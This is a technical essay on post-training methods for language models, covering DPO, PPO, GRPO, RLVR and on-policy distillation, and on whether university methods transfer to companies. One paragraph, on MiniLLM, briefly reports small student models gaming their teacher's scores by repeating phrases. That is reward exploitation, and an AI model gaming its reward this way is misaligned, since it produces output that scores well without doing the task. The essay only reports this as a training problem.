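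Both datasets of human preferences used to test DPO came from companies. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had collected the summary comparisons, and Anthropic had released the 170,000 dialogues for the third test. GPT-2 and GPT-4 also came from OpenAI. No company took part in the research, and deriving DPO required none of these resources. But without the data that companies had published, Stanford would have had to pay for labeling on a similar scale to test DPO on real human preferences.

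### From open models to Llama 3

Few people succeeded with DPO at first. Lambert says finding the right data and settings took until about autumn 2023. One important dataset was UltraFeedback, from a project led at Tsinghua University, in which GPT-4 rated other models' responses. Lambert describes it as the first prominent open collection of preferences from a model instead of people, and says it helped start a wave of work on DPO.

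Two models from that autumn persuaded many researchers that DPO worked. Zephyr-Beta, from the company Hugging Face, had 7 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest model in Stanford's tests. Tülu 2, from Ai2, went up to 70 billion. Ai2 later used DPO as the middle stage of Tülu 3, between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The strongest evidence of transfer came in July 2024, fourteen months after the DPO paper. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes post-training a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-J. Meta repeated the following procedure six times:

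1. Annotators talked to the latest models and compared replies from two of them. They rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and Meta trained only on the two stronger grades.
2. Meta fitted a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model wrote, typically, 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the model on these responses and other examples, many of them written by models.
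5. DPO then trained the result, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

At each stage Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings. It used the reward model only to filter data and, as Lambert and Timbers point out, did no online reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on responses it generates as it learns.

Meta said it chose DPO because it wanted a relatively simple procedure and more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". It had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of following precise instructions. Meta reported this comparison in a single sentence, without figures, so readers cannot check how well it had tuned PPO.

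Meta made two changes to the Stanford loss to use it at this scale. First, it left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both chosen and rejected replies, so the loss was pushing their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Second, it added an ordinary imitation term on the chosen reply, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that reply's probability from falling, which is the weakness in the last row of the table. Meta took this idea from earlier papers. It kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the Stanford code.

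Llama 3 is therefore a clear case of adoption, and Meta credited the Stanford paper. But Meta adapted the method. DPO as originally proposed trains once on a fixed dataset and has no reward model, while Meta collected new comparisons in every round and kept a reward model for selecting responses. The main benefit of DPO for Meta was that it could skip PPO.

### Whether well-tuned PPO is better

By early 2024, DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been trained using RLHF with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO was worse than DPO or whether researchers had been running it badly. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua University, and others worked at the company OpenPsi.

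They first looked at responses that appear in no preference pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the first two responses, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second has a probability of zero. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not reach this policy, because the KL penalty on a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

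The example is extreme because a real language model gives every response some probability, as the Stanford proof assumes. But an experiment with eight prompts and eight responses showed a similar effect. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable. PPO has an advantage here because it samples new responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them.

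Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested an iterated form of DPO, in which the latest model writes new responses, a reward model or program tests label them, and training repeats.

| Test | Base model | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, reward-model score | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
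| Share of safe replies | Llama 2, 7 billion | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming (APPS) | Code Llama, 34 billion | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Interview-level programming (APPS) | Code Llama, 34 billion | 10.1% | not run | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | Code Llama, 34 billion | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, PPO had a moderate lead. When GPT-4 compared replies, PPO beat plain DPO 42% of the time, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against iterated DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%. On safety, iterated DPO matched PPO but gave much less helpful answers. DPO's worst results were in programming, where it made the model worse than SFT alone. On CodeContests, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems.

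The programming results suggest that DPO is a poor choice where a reliable automatic check exists, which is relevant to how companies later trained reasoning models. Code can be run and checked automatically, so PPO received a direct reward for each correct solution, while DPO had to learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Human preferences can't be checked this way, so the results don't establish which method learns them better.

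PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64 samples, it scored only 18.0% on the introductory problems, less than half of SFT's score. Normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised this to 44.4%. A group that ran PPO with poor settings could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning was harmful. Model size mattered as well. On the same problems, PPO did slightly worse than SFT with 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points better with 13 billion and 5.8 points better with 34 billion, so a laboratory that could afford only the smallest model would have missed PPO's advantage.

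Ivison and colleagues, mostly at Ai2 and the University of Washington, found a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a bigger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. If that is right, a team with limited time would probably do better to improve its preference data before replacing DPO with PPO.

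The main argument for accepting DPO's somewhat lower performance is that it requires less memory and computing. DPO needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a team can compute its probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. DPO also generates no responses during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for InstructGPT's SFT and 60 for PPO with its added pretraining updates. DPO trains on existing responses, as SFT does, so it would probably use an amount much closer to the SFT figure. Neither figure includes human labeling, which DPO does not reduce because it also needs preference pairs.

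The evidence therefore favors PPO for a team with the resources to run and tune it, at least on programming and probably slightly on dialogue. Meta's report is the main evidence against this, and it deserves some weight because Meta certainly had the resources for PPO. But the Tsinghua group's largest model was less than a tenth the size of Meta's, and outsiders can't inspect Meta's private comparison, so the question remains open for very large models.

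### Rivals and variants

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several concurrent methods from other researchers who were also trying to avoid reinforcement learning. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), from Google, increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses until it reaches a set size, and adds an imitation term. RRHF, from Alibaba and Tsinghua, ranks several responses at once but still uses a reward model to order them. Companies might therefore have arrived at a simple replacement for PPO without Stanford. DPO added a proof that its loss has the same optimum as RLHF, which may explain some of its appeal.

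The large number of variants that followed owed something to how cheap DPO was to modify, since a new version often changes only a line or two of code. Four became especially well known:

- Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Google DeepMind, aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, so training stops pushing them apart once they reach it.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Stanford and the company Contextual AI, needs only a label of good or bad on single responses instead of preference pairs.
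- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from the Korean university KAIST, adds a preference term to the SFT loss and does without a reference model.
- Simple preference optimization (SimPO), from the University of Virginia and Princeton, also drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, so that long replies gain no advantage from their length.

Universities produced or helped produce three of these methods. Their practical value is less clear. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which the original DPO consistently beat two versions without a reference model. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. A later controlled test of 20 variants also bears on this question. DPO tends to make replies longer, and Liu and colleagues credit RRHF and SimPO with first normalizing for length. The start-up Liquid AI did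 use a length-normalized form of DPO for its LFM2 models in November 2025.

### Where DPO remained in use in 2025 and 2026

Several other developers still used DPO in 2025, usually as one stage in a longer training process. Hugging Face applied it to SmolLM3 in July, after SFT. Ai2 did the same with Olmo 3, using pairs in which a strong model had written the preferred reply and a much weaker one the rejected reply. Both developers used DPO on reasoning traces, the written-out working of reasoning models. In December, NVIDIA combined DPO with a second preference loss in a single stage of training on fixed data for Nemotron 3. For LFM2 and Olmo 3, DPO was preparation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not a replacement for it.

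DPO is much less visible in recent recipes for the most capable open models. In their June 2026 survey, Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for DeepSeek's models from R1 to V4, Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 or Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Most of these recipes center on reinforcement learning, and some then distill several specialist models into one. The survey only outlines each recipe, so it could omit a minor DPO stage. MiMo's specialist models, for instance, went through older styles of post-training that may have included DPO.

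The evidence also doesn't show that all these companies dropped DPO. The survey lists no DPO for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 either, so DeepSeek may never have used it in this line of models. NVIDIA comes closest to a documented change. Nemotron 3 had a DPO stage in December 2025, while the outline for Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, goes directly from SFT to two rounds of distillation. But the larger model may have had a different recipe from the start.

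Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, says that DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, but that most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He thinks a team using DPO will get a good model but not the best one. This is partly because DPO uses a fixed dataset, so the model can learn only from responses that someone has already collected and compared.

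## GRPO, verifiable rewards and on-policy distillation, 2024–2026

PPO trains a model on responses it has just written, so the model is not limited to a fixed dataset. But PPO also trains a value network, usually about as large as the policy. In February 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO without the value network. Over the next two years GRPO became a standard way to train reasoning models. By 2026 several companies had added a stage of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the responses and a teacher model scores every token.

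### How GRPO works

PPO takes its baseline from a value network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed this network in *DeepSeekMath* because it uses a lot of memory and computing and is hard to train for language. Training is hard because a reward model usually scores only the finished response, while the value network has to predict that score accurately at every token.

GRPO gets its baseline from sampling. For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and a reward function scores them. Every token in response $i$ then receives the same advantage,

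$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The rest of the objective looks much like PPO's:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{t} m_{i,t}}{|y_i|}\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$.

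Shao and colleagues also moved the KL penalty from the reward, where RLHF usually puts it, directly into the objective, so it no longer affects the advantages. GRPO estimates the penalty for each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token twice the policy's probability, the estimate is about 0.31.

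In the question about 18 birds, half leave and then 3 return, so 12 remain. If the policy writes four solutions and only one reaches 12, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get +1.5 and −0.5.) STaR would have trained only on the right solution, while GRPO also makes the wrong ones less likely. When all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the policy.

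### The leave-one-out baseline

Using other responses to the same prompt as a baseline was not new. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper from the company Cohere that appeared in the same month as GRPO, revived a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out and credited it to a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. Each response's baseline, $b_i$, is the average reward of the others in its group. With $k$ responses, the update given in *Aligning to What?* (2025) amounts to

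$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-b_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad b_i=\frac{r_1+\dots+r_k-r_i}{k-1}.$$

For the birds, the right solution gets $1 - 0 = +1$, and each wrong one gets $0 - 1/3 \approx -0.33$.

Leaving a response out of its own baseline satisfies Williams's condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled output. The group mean in GRPO violates this slightly because it includes the response's own reward. The violation is harmless, since

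$$r_i-b_i=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean. The two baselines therefore differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 for four responses and less than 2% above 1 for 64. What really separates the methods is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that changes from question to question:

| Right solutions | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong | Leave-one-out: right | Leave-one-out: wrong |
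|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 64 | +7.94 | −0.13 | +1.00 | −0.02 |
| 32 of 64 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.51 | −0.51 |

For any one question, the two methods update the policy in the same direction. But GRPO gives relatively more weight to questions that the policy almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. This may help on hard questions, where a right solution is rare and valuable, but it may also magnify the effect of an accident, such as a lucky guess or a mistake in the answer key.

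Cohere's researchers argued more broadly that PPO was unnecessarily complicated for a model that pretraining had already made capable. They reported that even plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across all their datasets and base models, and that the leave-one-out version beat both PPO and DPO. They also treated a whole response, rather than each token, as a single action. These results conflict with the Tsinghua group's finding that PPO does well when carefully tuned, so they may partly reflect how hard PPO is to tune. Still, two companies had independently concluded in the same month that the value network was unnecessary, and a university had published a suitable replacement five years earlier.

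### The original results and who produced them

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 responses per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, where GPT-4 had scored 52.9%. It also rose on Chinese tests that had no questions in the reinforcement learning data, including from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH.

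These scores compare the same model before and after GRPO, so they show that this reinforcement learning helped, but not that GRPO beats PPO. Most of the model's ability came from earlier training. After pretraining on a very large collection of mathematical web pages, the model scored 36.2% on MATH with worked examples in its prompt. SFT then added 10.6 points and GRPO added 4.9. The experiment mainly tested the group baseline, because the researchers updated the policy only once on each batch. The policy was therefore still identical to the one that had generated the responses, and the clip should have had no effect.

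The rewards came from a learned reward model, although mathematical answers are easy to check with a program. Shao and colleagues also described a version with process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so a mistake also lowers the advantage of the tokens before it.

All eleven authors listed DeepSeek as an affiliation. The first three, Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu, also listed Tsinghua University or Peking University, and a note says they did the work during internships at DeepSeek. They were three of the paper's four core contributors. GRPO is therefore academic under the byline rule, while the result under the employer rule depends on how one classifies interns. Under the resource rule it belongs to DeepSeek, which provided the base model and a place to do the research.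 It seems fairest to call GRPO a DeepSeek method that university interns helped create.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

GRPO changes how an algorithm turns rewards into advantages. Where the rewards come from is a separate choice, and people often confuse the two because DeepSeek's best-known model combined GRPO with automatic checks. Four well-known projects show all the combinations:

| Project | Source of the reward | Algorithm |
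|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Learned reward model | PPO |
| DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Learned reward model | GRPO |
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | Program that checks the response | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning stage, January 2025 | Rules that check the response | GRPO |

*Tulu 3* (2024), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers replaced the reward model with a verification function. This function can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or count the words in a response to an instruction such as "answer in fewer than 100 words". It cannot check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so the team used RLVR as the last stage of training, after SFT and DPO. RLVR brought targeted gains on benchmarks such as GSM8K without reducing the model's performance on other tasks.

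Models were trained with verifiable rewards before the method had that name. The Tülu team acknowledged that earlier work had used such rewards to improve mathematics alone, and said its own contribution was to extend them to several kinds of task within a general training recipe. In February 2022 OpenAI trained a theorem prover on proofs that a computer had accepted, and a month later Stanford's STaR trained on answers that matched a key. Both used a simple form of the idea, filtering and fine-tuning. In April 2024 the Tsinghua group that compared DPO with PPO rewarded programs for passing tests. Ai2 and the University of Washington deserve credit for the name and for a public recipe, but no single institution can claim to have invented the practice.

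### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became famous through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company first ran an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied GRPO to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes the rewards as simple rules. Some rules checked accuracy by matching an answer or running code, and others checked that the response followed the required format, with the reasoning marked off from the answer.

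R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure for the released model:

1. Researchers collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them, which they called a cold start.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the model's reasoning, using rules for accuracy, format and consistency of language.
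3. The resulting model wrote many responses. The researchers kept the best, added data on tasks such as writing, and ran SFT again on about 800,000 examples in total.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of request. It added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Much of this procedure was familiar. The third step is the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning used in STaR and expert iteration, and the fourth includes RLHF. But earlier recipes relied mainly on SFT, with a modest amount of reinforcement learning, whereas Lambert and Timbers describe large-scale reinforcement learning as the main driver of R1, with SFT used to prepare for it and refine its results. According to the survey, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards while the reasoning skills were fragile, and added learned preferences only once those skills were well established.

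DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the model in the GRPO paper, although it uses only 37 billion for any given token. Lambert and Timbers also list GRPO as part of V3's own post-training in December 2024. GRPO therefore kept working at a much larger scale, but this transfer took place within one company.

### Four revisions of GRPO

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Researchers soon found problems with it. One was that the objective divides by $|y_i|$. If one wrong solution has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Another was that the clip makes it hard for an unusual but useful step to become common. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token that starts with a probability of 1% is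 no longer reinforced once it reaches 1.2%.

Four revisions from 2025 became especially well known:

- DAPO, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raises the upper clipping limit and drops the KL penalty. It also skips questions whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, and averages the loss over all the tokens in a group.
- Dr. GRPO, from Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University, removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation.
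- CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits the size of each token's probability ratio but keeps every token in the gradient, whereas PPO's clip can remove a token's contribution entirely.
- GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, calculates one ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token, on the reasoning that the reward also applies to the whole response.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and its advantages for the four bird solutions are +0.75 and −0.25. These are the leave-one-out values multiplied by 3/4, so the revision brings GRPO back very close to the Amsterdam baseline.

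Universities worked with company laboratories on the first two revisions, and companies produced the other two alone. Other researchers could adopt the changes separately. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, trained a mathematical model with ordinary GRPO advantages but followed DAPO in raising the clipping limit and removing the KL penalty. Because researchers can combine the changes in this way, it is difficult to tell from adoption alone which one was useful. That requires controlled comparisons at larger scale.

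### Feedback on every token

All these methods still judge a response by its result. If one of the wrong bird solutions reads "18 − 3 = 15", GRPO gives the harmless "18" the same advantage of −0.58 as the mistaken subtraction. Process supervision can find the mistake, but someone has to label steps or train a model to judge them. On-policy distillation gets a separate score for each token from a teacher, usually a stronger model or one that specializes in the task.

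The student first writes a response. The teacher does not write anything. It processes the student's text and calculates, at each position, how probable it would have made the token that the student chose. The loss is the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

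where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The advantage of a token is the same log-ratio with its sign reversed, $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$.

Suppose that after "18" the student gives the minus sign a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, which would halve the number first, gives it 0.06. The advantage is $\log(0.06/0.6)\approx-2.3$, so training makes the minus sign less likely at that point. If the student writes a division sign in another response, and gives it a probability of 0.2 where the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +1.4. The advantage is zero when both models give a token the same probability. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the group advantage with this log-ratio.

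The direction of the divergence matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Imitating a teacher's text, as Alpaca did, approximately minimizes the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the teacher's responses. Imagine a teacher that gives each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and a bad answer 1% of the time, and two imperfect students:

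| Student | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence favors the student that gives the bad answer a third of the time, because that student covers both good answers. The reverse divergence favors the student that has settled on one good answer, but that student's answers are less varied, which is a drawback for tasks such as creative writing.

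### From DAgger to language models

The main reason for having the student model generate the text it trains on comes from robotics. A learner trained only on an expert's actions never sees what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a general remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger.

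They started from a known result. If a learner makes the wrong choice with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. This is because one mistake can lead the learner into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 10 mistakes for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

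DAgger begins by training a policy on the expert's recorded actions. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an error bound that grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, as long as the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake. The algorithm did better than earlier approaches on both a driving game, with a human expert, and *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

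The same argument applies to language models because their responses can be thousands of steps long. Two groups published on-policy distillation for language models in June 2023. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) said they drew heavily on imitation learning and cited the DAgger paper. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), lets the researcher choose what share of the training text comes from the student and which divergence to minimize. They did not claim to be the first to train on student text, since ImitKD had used a mixture of student text and fixed data in 2020.

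Agarwal and colleagues distilled a fine-tuned teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students of three sizes, from 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the three sizes, training students on their own text improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The best divergence depended on the task, so these gains support sampling from the student more than they support the reverse KL in particular. They also combined distillation with reinforcement learning in a single objective, as companies later did with much larger models.

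The other group, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), argued specifically for the reverse divergence in *MiniLLM*. They derived its gradient from the policy gradient theorem, which also underlies REINFORCE. In a simple version of the method, small students learned to repeat phrases because the teacher scored them highly, another case of a policy exploiting its reward. The objective also favored short responses so strongly that students produced empty ones. The researchers fixed the repetition by giving the teacher's probabilities a 20% weight in the sampling, and the short responses by correcting for length. With teachers of up to 13 billion parameters, their students beat those from standard distillation on all five test sets.

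Both papers have ties to universities and companies. Yuxian Gu, the first author of *MiniLLM*, listed both Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research and contributed during an internship at Microsoft. Of the other three authors, two worked at Microsoft and one at Tsinghua. The GKD paper has seven authors, who all listed Google DeepMind, and two of them also listed Mila or the University of Toronto. The clearest university contribution is DAgger. Its principle that a learner should get an expert's advice on situations it has reached itself transferred from video games to language models. On-policy distillation modifies DAgger's algorithm. It usually discards old responses instead of collecting them, and uses the teacher's probabilities instead of a single best action.

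### Many teachers and one student

In January 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used on-policy distillation for a new purpose, combining specialist models into one. Distillation had mostly served to make small models from large ones. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw problem, in which training a model to improve one skill makes it worse at another. To address this, Xiaomi first trained a general model with SFT, then trained separate teachers for areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly with reinforcement learning. Finally, the general model became the student. It wrote responses to prompts from every area, and the teacher for each prompt's area scored each token.

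By default, Xiaomi also added an ordinary reward for the final result, so the full advantage was

$$\hat{A}_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha\,\hat{A}_{\mathrm{outcome}},$$

where the second term can come from GRPO and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The model has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any token. Six of the twelve published comparisons show the range of results:

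| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

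The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, though often by less than a point. The last two rows contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance across all domains. On web search, the student closed only about a third of its gap to the teacher. In creative writing, where the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation, it got worse. This would fit the loss of variety expected from a reverse KL, but Xiaomi did not test that explanation. The scores above the teachers' level are also hard to interpret, because the added reward for correct results could have produced them without distillation.

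Other companies adopted the multi-teacher form within months. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, had already used six specialists, but it combined them through SFT on their outputs followed by a joint run of GRPO. For V4, in April 2026, DeepSeek switched to on-policy distillation and used GRPO to train the teachers rather than the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO in its own area, and one student then learns from all of them with a reverse-KL loss.

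*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that V4's training used more than ten teachers and compared the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Xiaomi's loss uses only the token that the student wrote, which gives a noisier estimate but requires far less data from the teacher at each position.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June 2026, also with more than ten teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a substantially redesigned procedure that takes the student through SFT, RLVR and a warm-up before distillation. NVIDIA ran the distillation twice and, according to Lambert and Timbers, refreshed the teachers in between. The company used a similar stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super that autumn. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists four specialists, in alignment, visual tool use, visual reasoning and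 video. They supplied 90% of the mix. The other 10% came from a "self-anchor", apparently a copy of the student that keeps it from drifting.

The citations in these reports show some of the method's ancestry. Xiaomi cited both 2023 papers on on-policy distillation, and DeepSeek cited *MiniLLM*. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all cited a 2025 article on the technique from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which may have done as much as the research papers to make it popular. The largest teacher in the 2023 papers had 13 billion parameters, so sampling from the student has clearly transferred to much larger models. The support for reverse KL is weaker, since *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model that learned from four teachers with a forward-KL loss, calculated from each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, on the student's own responses.

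Lambert and Timbers give an organizational reason for the change as well as a technical one. Separate teams can train specialist models at the same time instead of competing over a single large run. This favors companies with many staff. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, Lambert recalls that even the simpler three-stage recipe for Olmo 3 strained Ai2's capacity to organize the work. NVIDIA's distillation of Nemotron 3.5 Super also ran on 128 nodes of its GB200 processors, far more hardware than most university departments have.

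Multi-teacher distillation was spreading quickly by mid-2026 but was not universal. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it in the recipe for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January, which went from SFT to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning but combined them through SFT on their written reasoning, much as DeepSeek had done with V3.2. Zhipu's GLM-5 is harder to classify because its recipe includes distillation between successive stages of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA itself used the multi-teacher stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the Lightning model released alongside it.

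## How origins distort estimates of whether academic methods transfer

GRPO could count as a success for university or company research, depending on how one classifies the university interns who helped create it at DeepSeek. Few methods become widely used, so a handful of such decisions can change how well academic research appears to transfer.

### Ten methods under three rules

The byline rule looks for any university author, the employer rule for the lead author's main workplace, and the resource rule for whoever supplied the staff time, data and compute, leaving the pretrained model aside. Ten well-known methods come out as follows:

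| Method | Byline rule | Employer rule | Resource rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2017 | Company | Company | Company |
| RLHF on language models, 2019 | Company | Company | Company |
| STaR, 2022 | University | University | Mixed |
| Process supervision, 2022–2023 | Company | Company | Company |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Company | Company | Company |
| Self-Instruct, 2022 | University | University | University |
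| DPO, 2023 | University | University | University |
| On-policy distillation, 2023 | University | Company | Company |
| GRPO, 2024 | University | Company | Company |
| RLVR, 2024 | University | Independent institute | Independent institute |
| **University total** | **6 of 10** | **3 of 10** | **2 of 10** |

The university share falls from 60% to 30% to 20%, and four methods account for the whole difference.

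GRPO counts as academic by its byline because the interns also listed their universities. It counts as DeepSeek's under the other two rules, although a reader who thinks a doctoral student's main workplace is always the university could reasonably count it as academic under the employer rule. On-policy distillation is similar because two of the Google DeepMind authors also had academic affiliations.

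RLVR's category depends on how Ai2 is classified, because Ai2 led the Tülu 3 project and the University of Washington took part. Counting Ai2 as a university would raise the employer total to four and the resource total to three.

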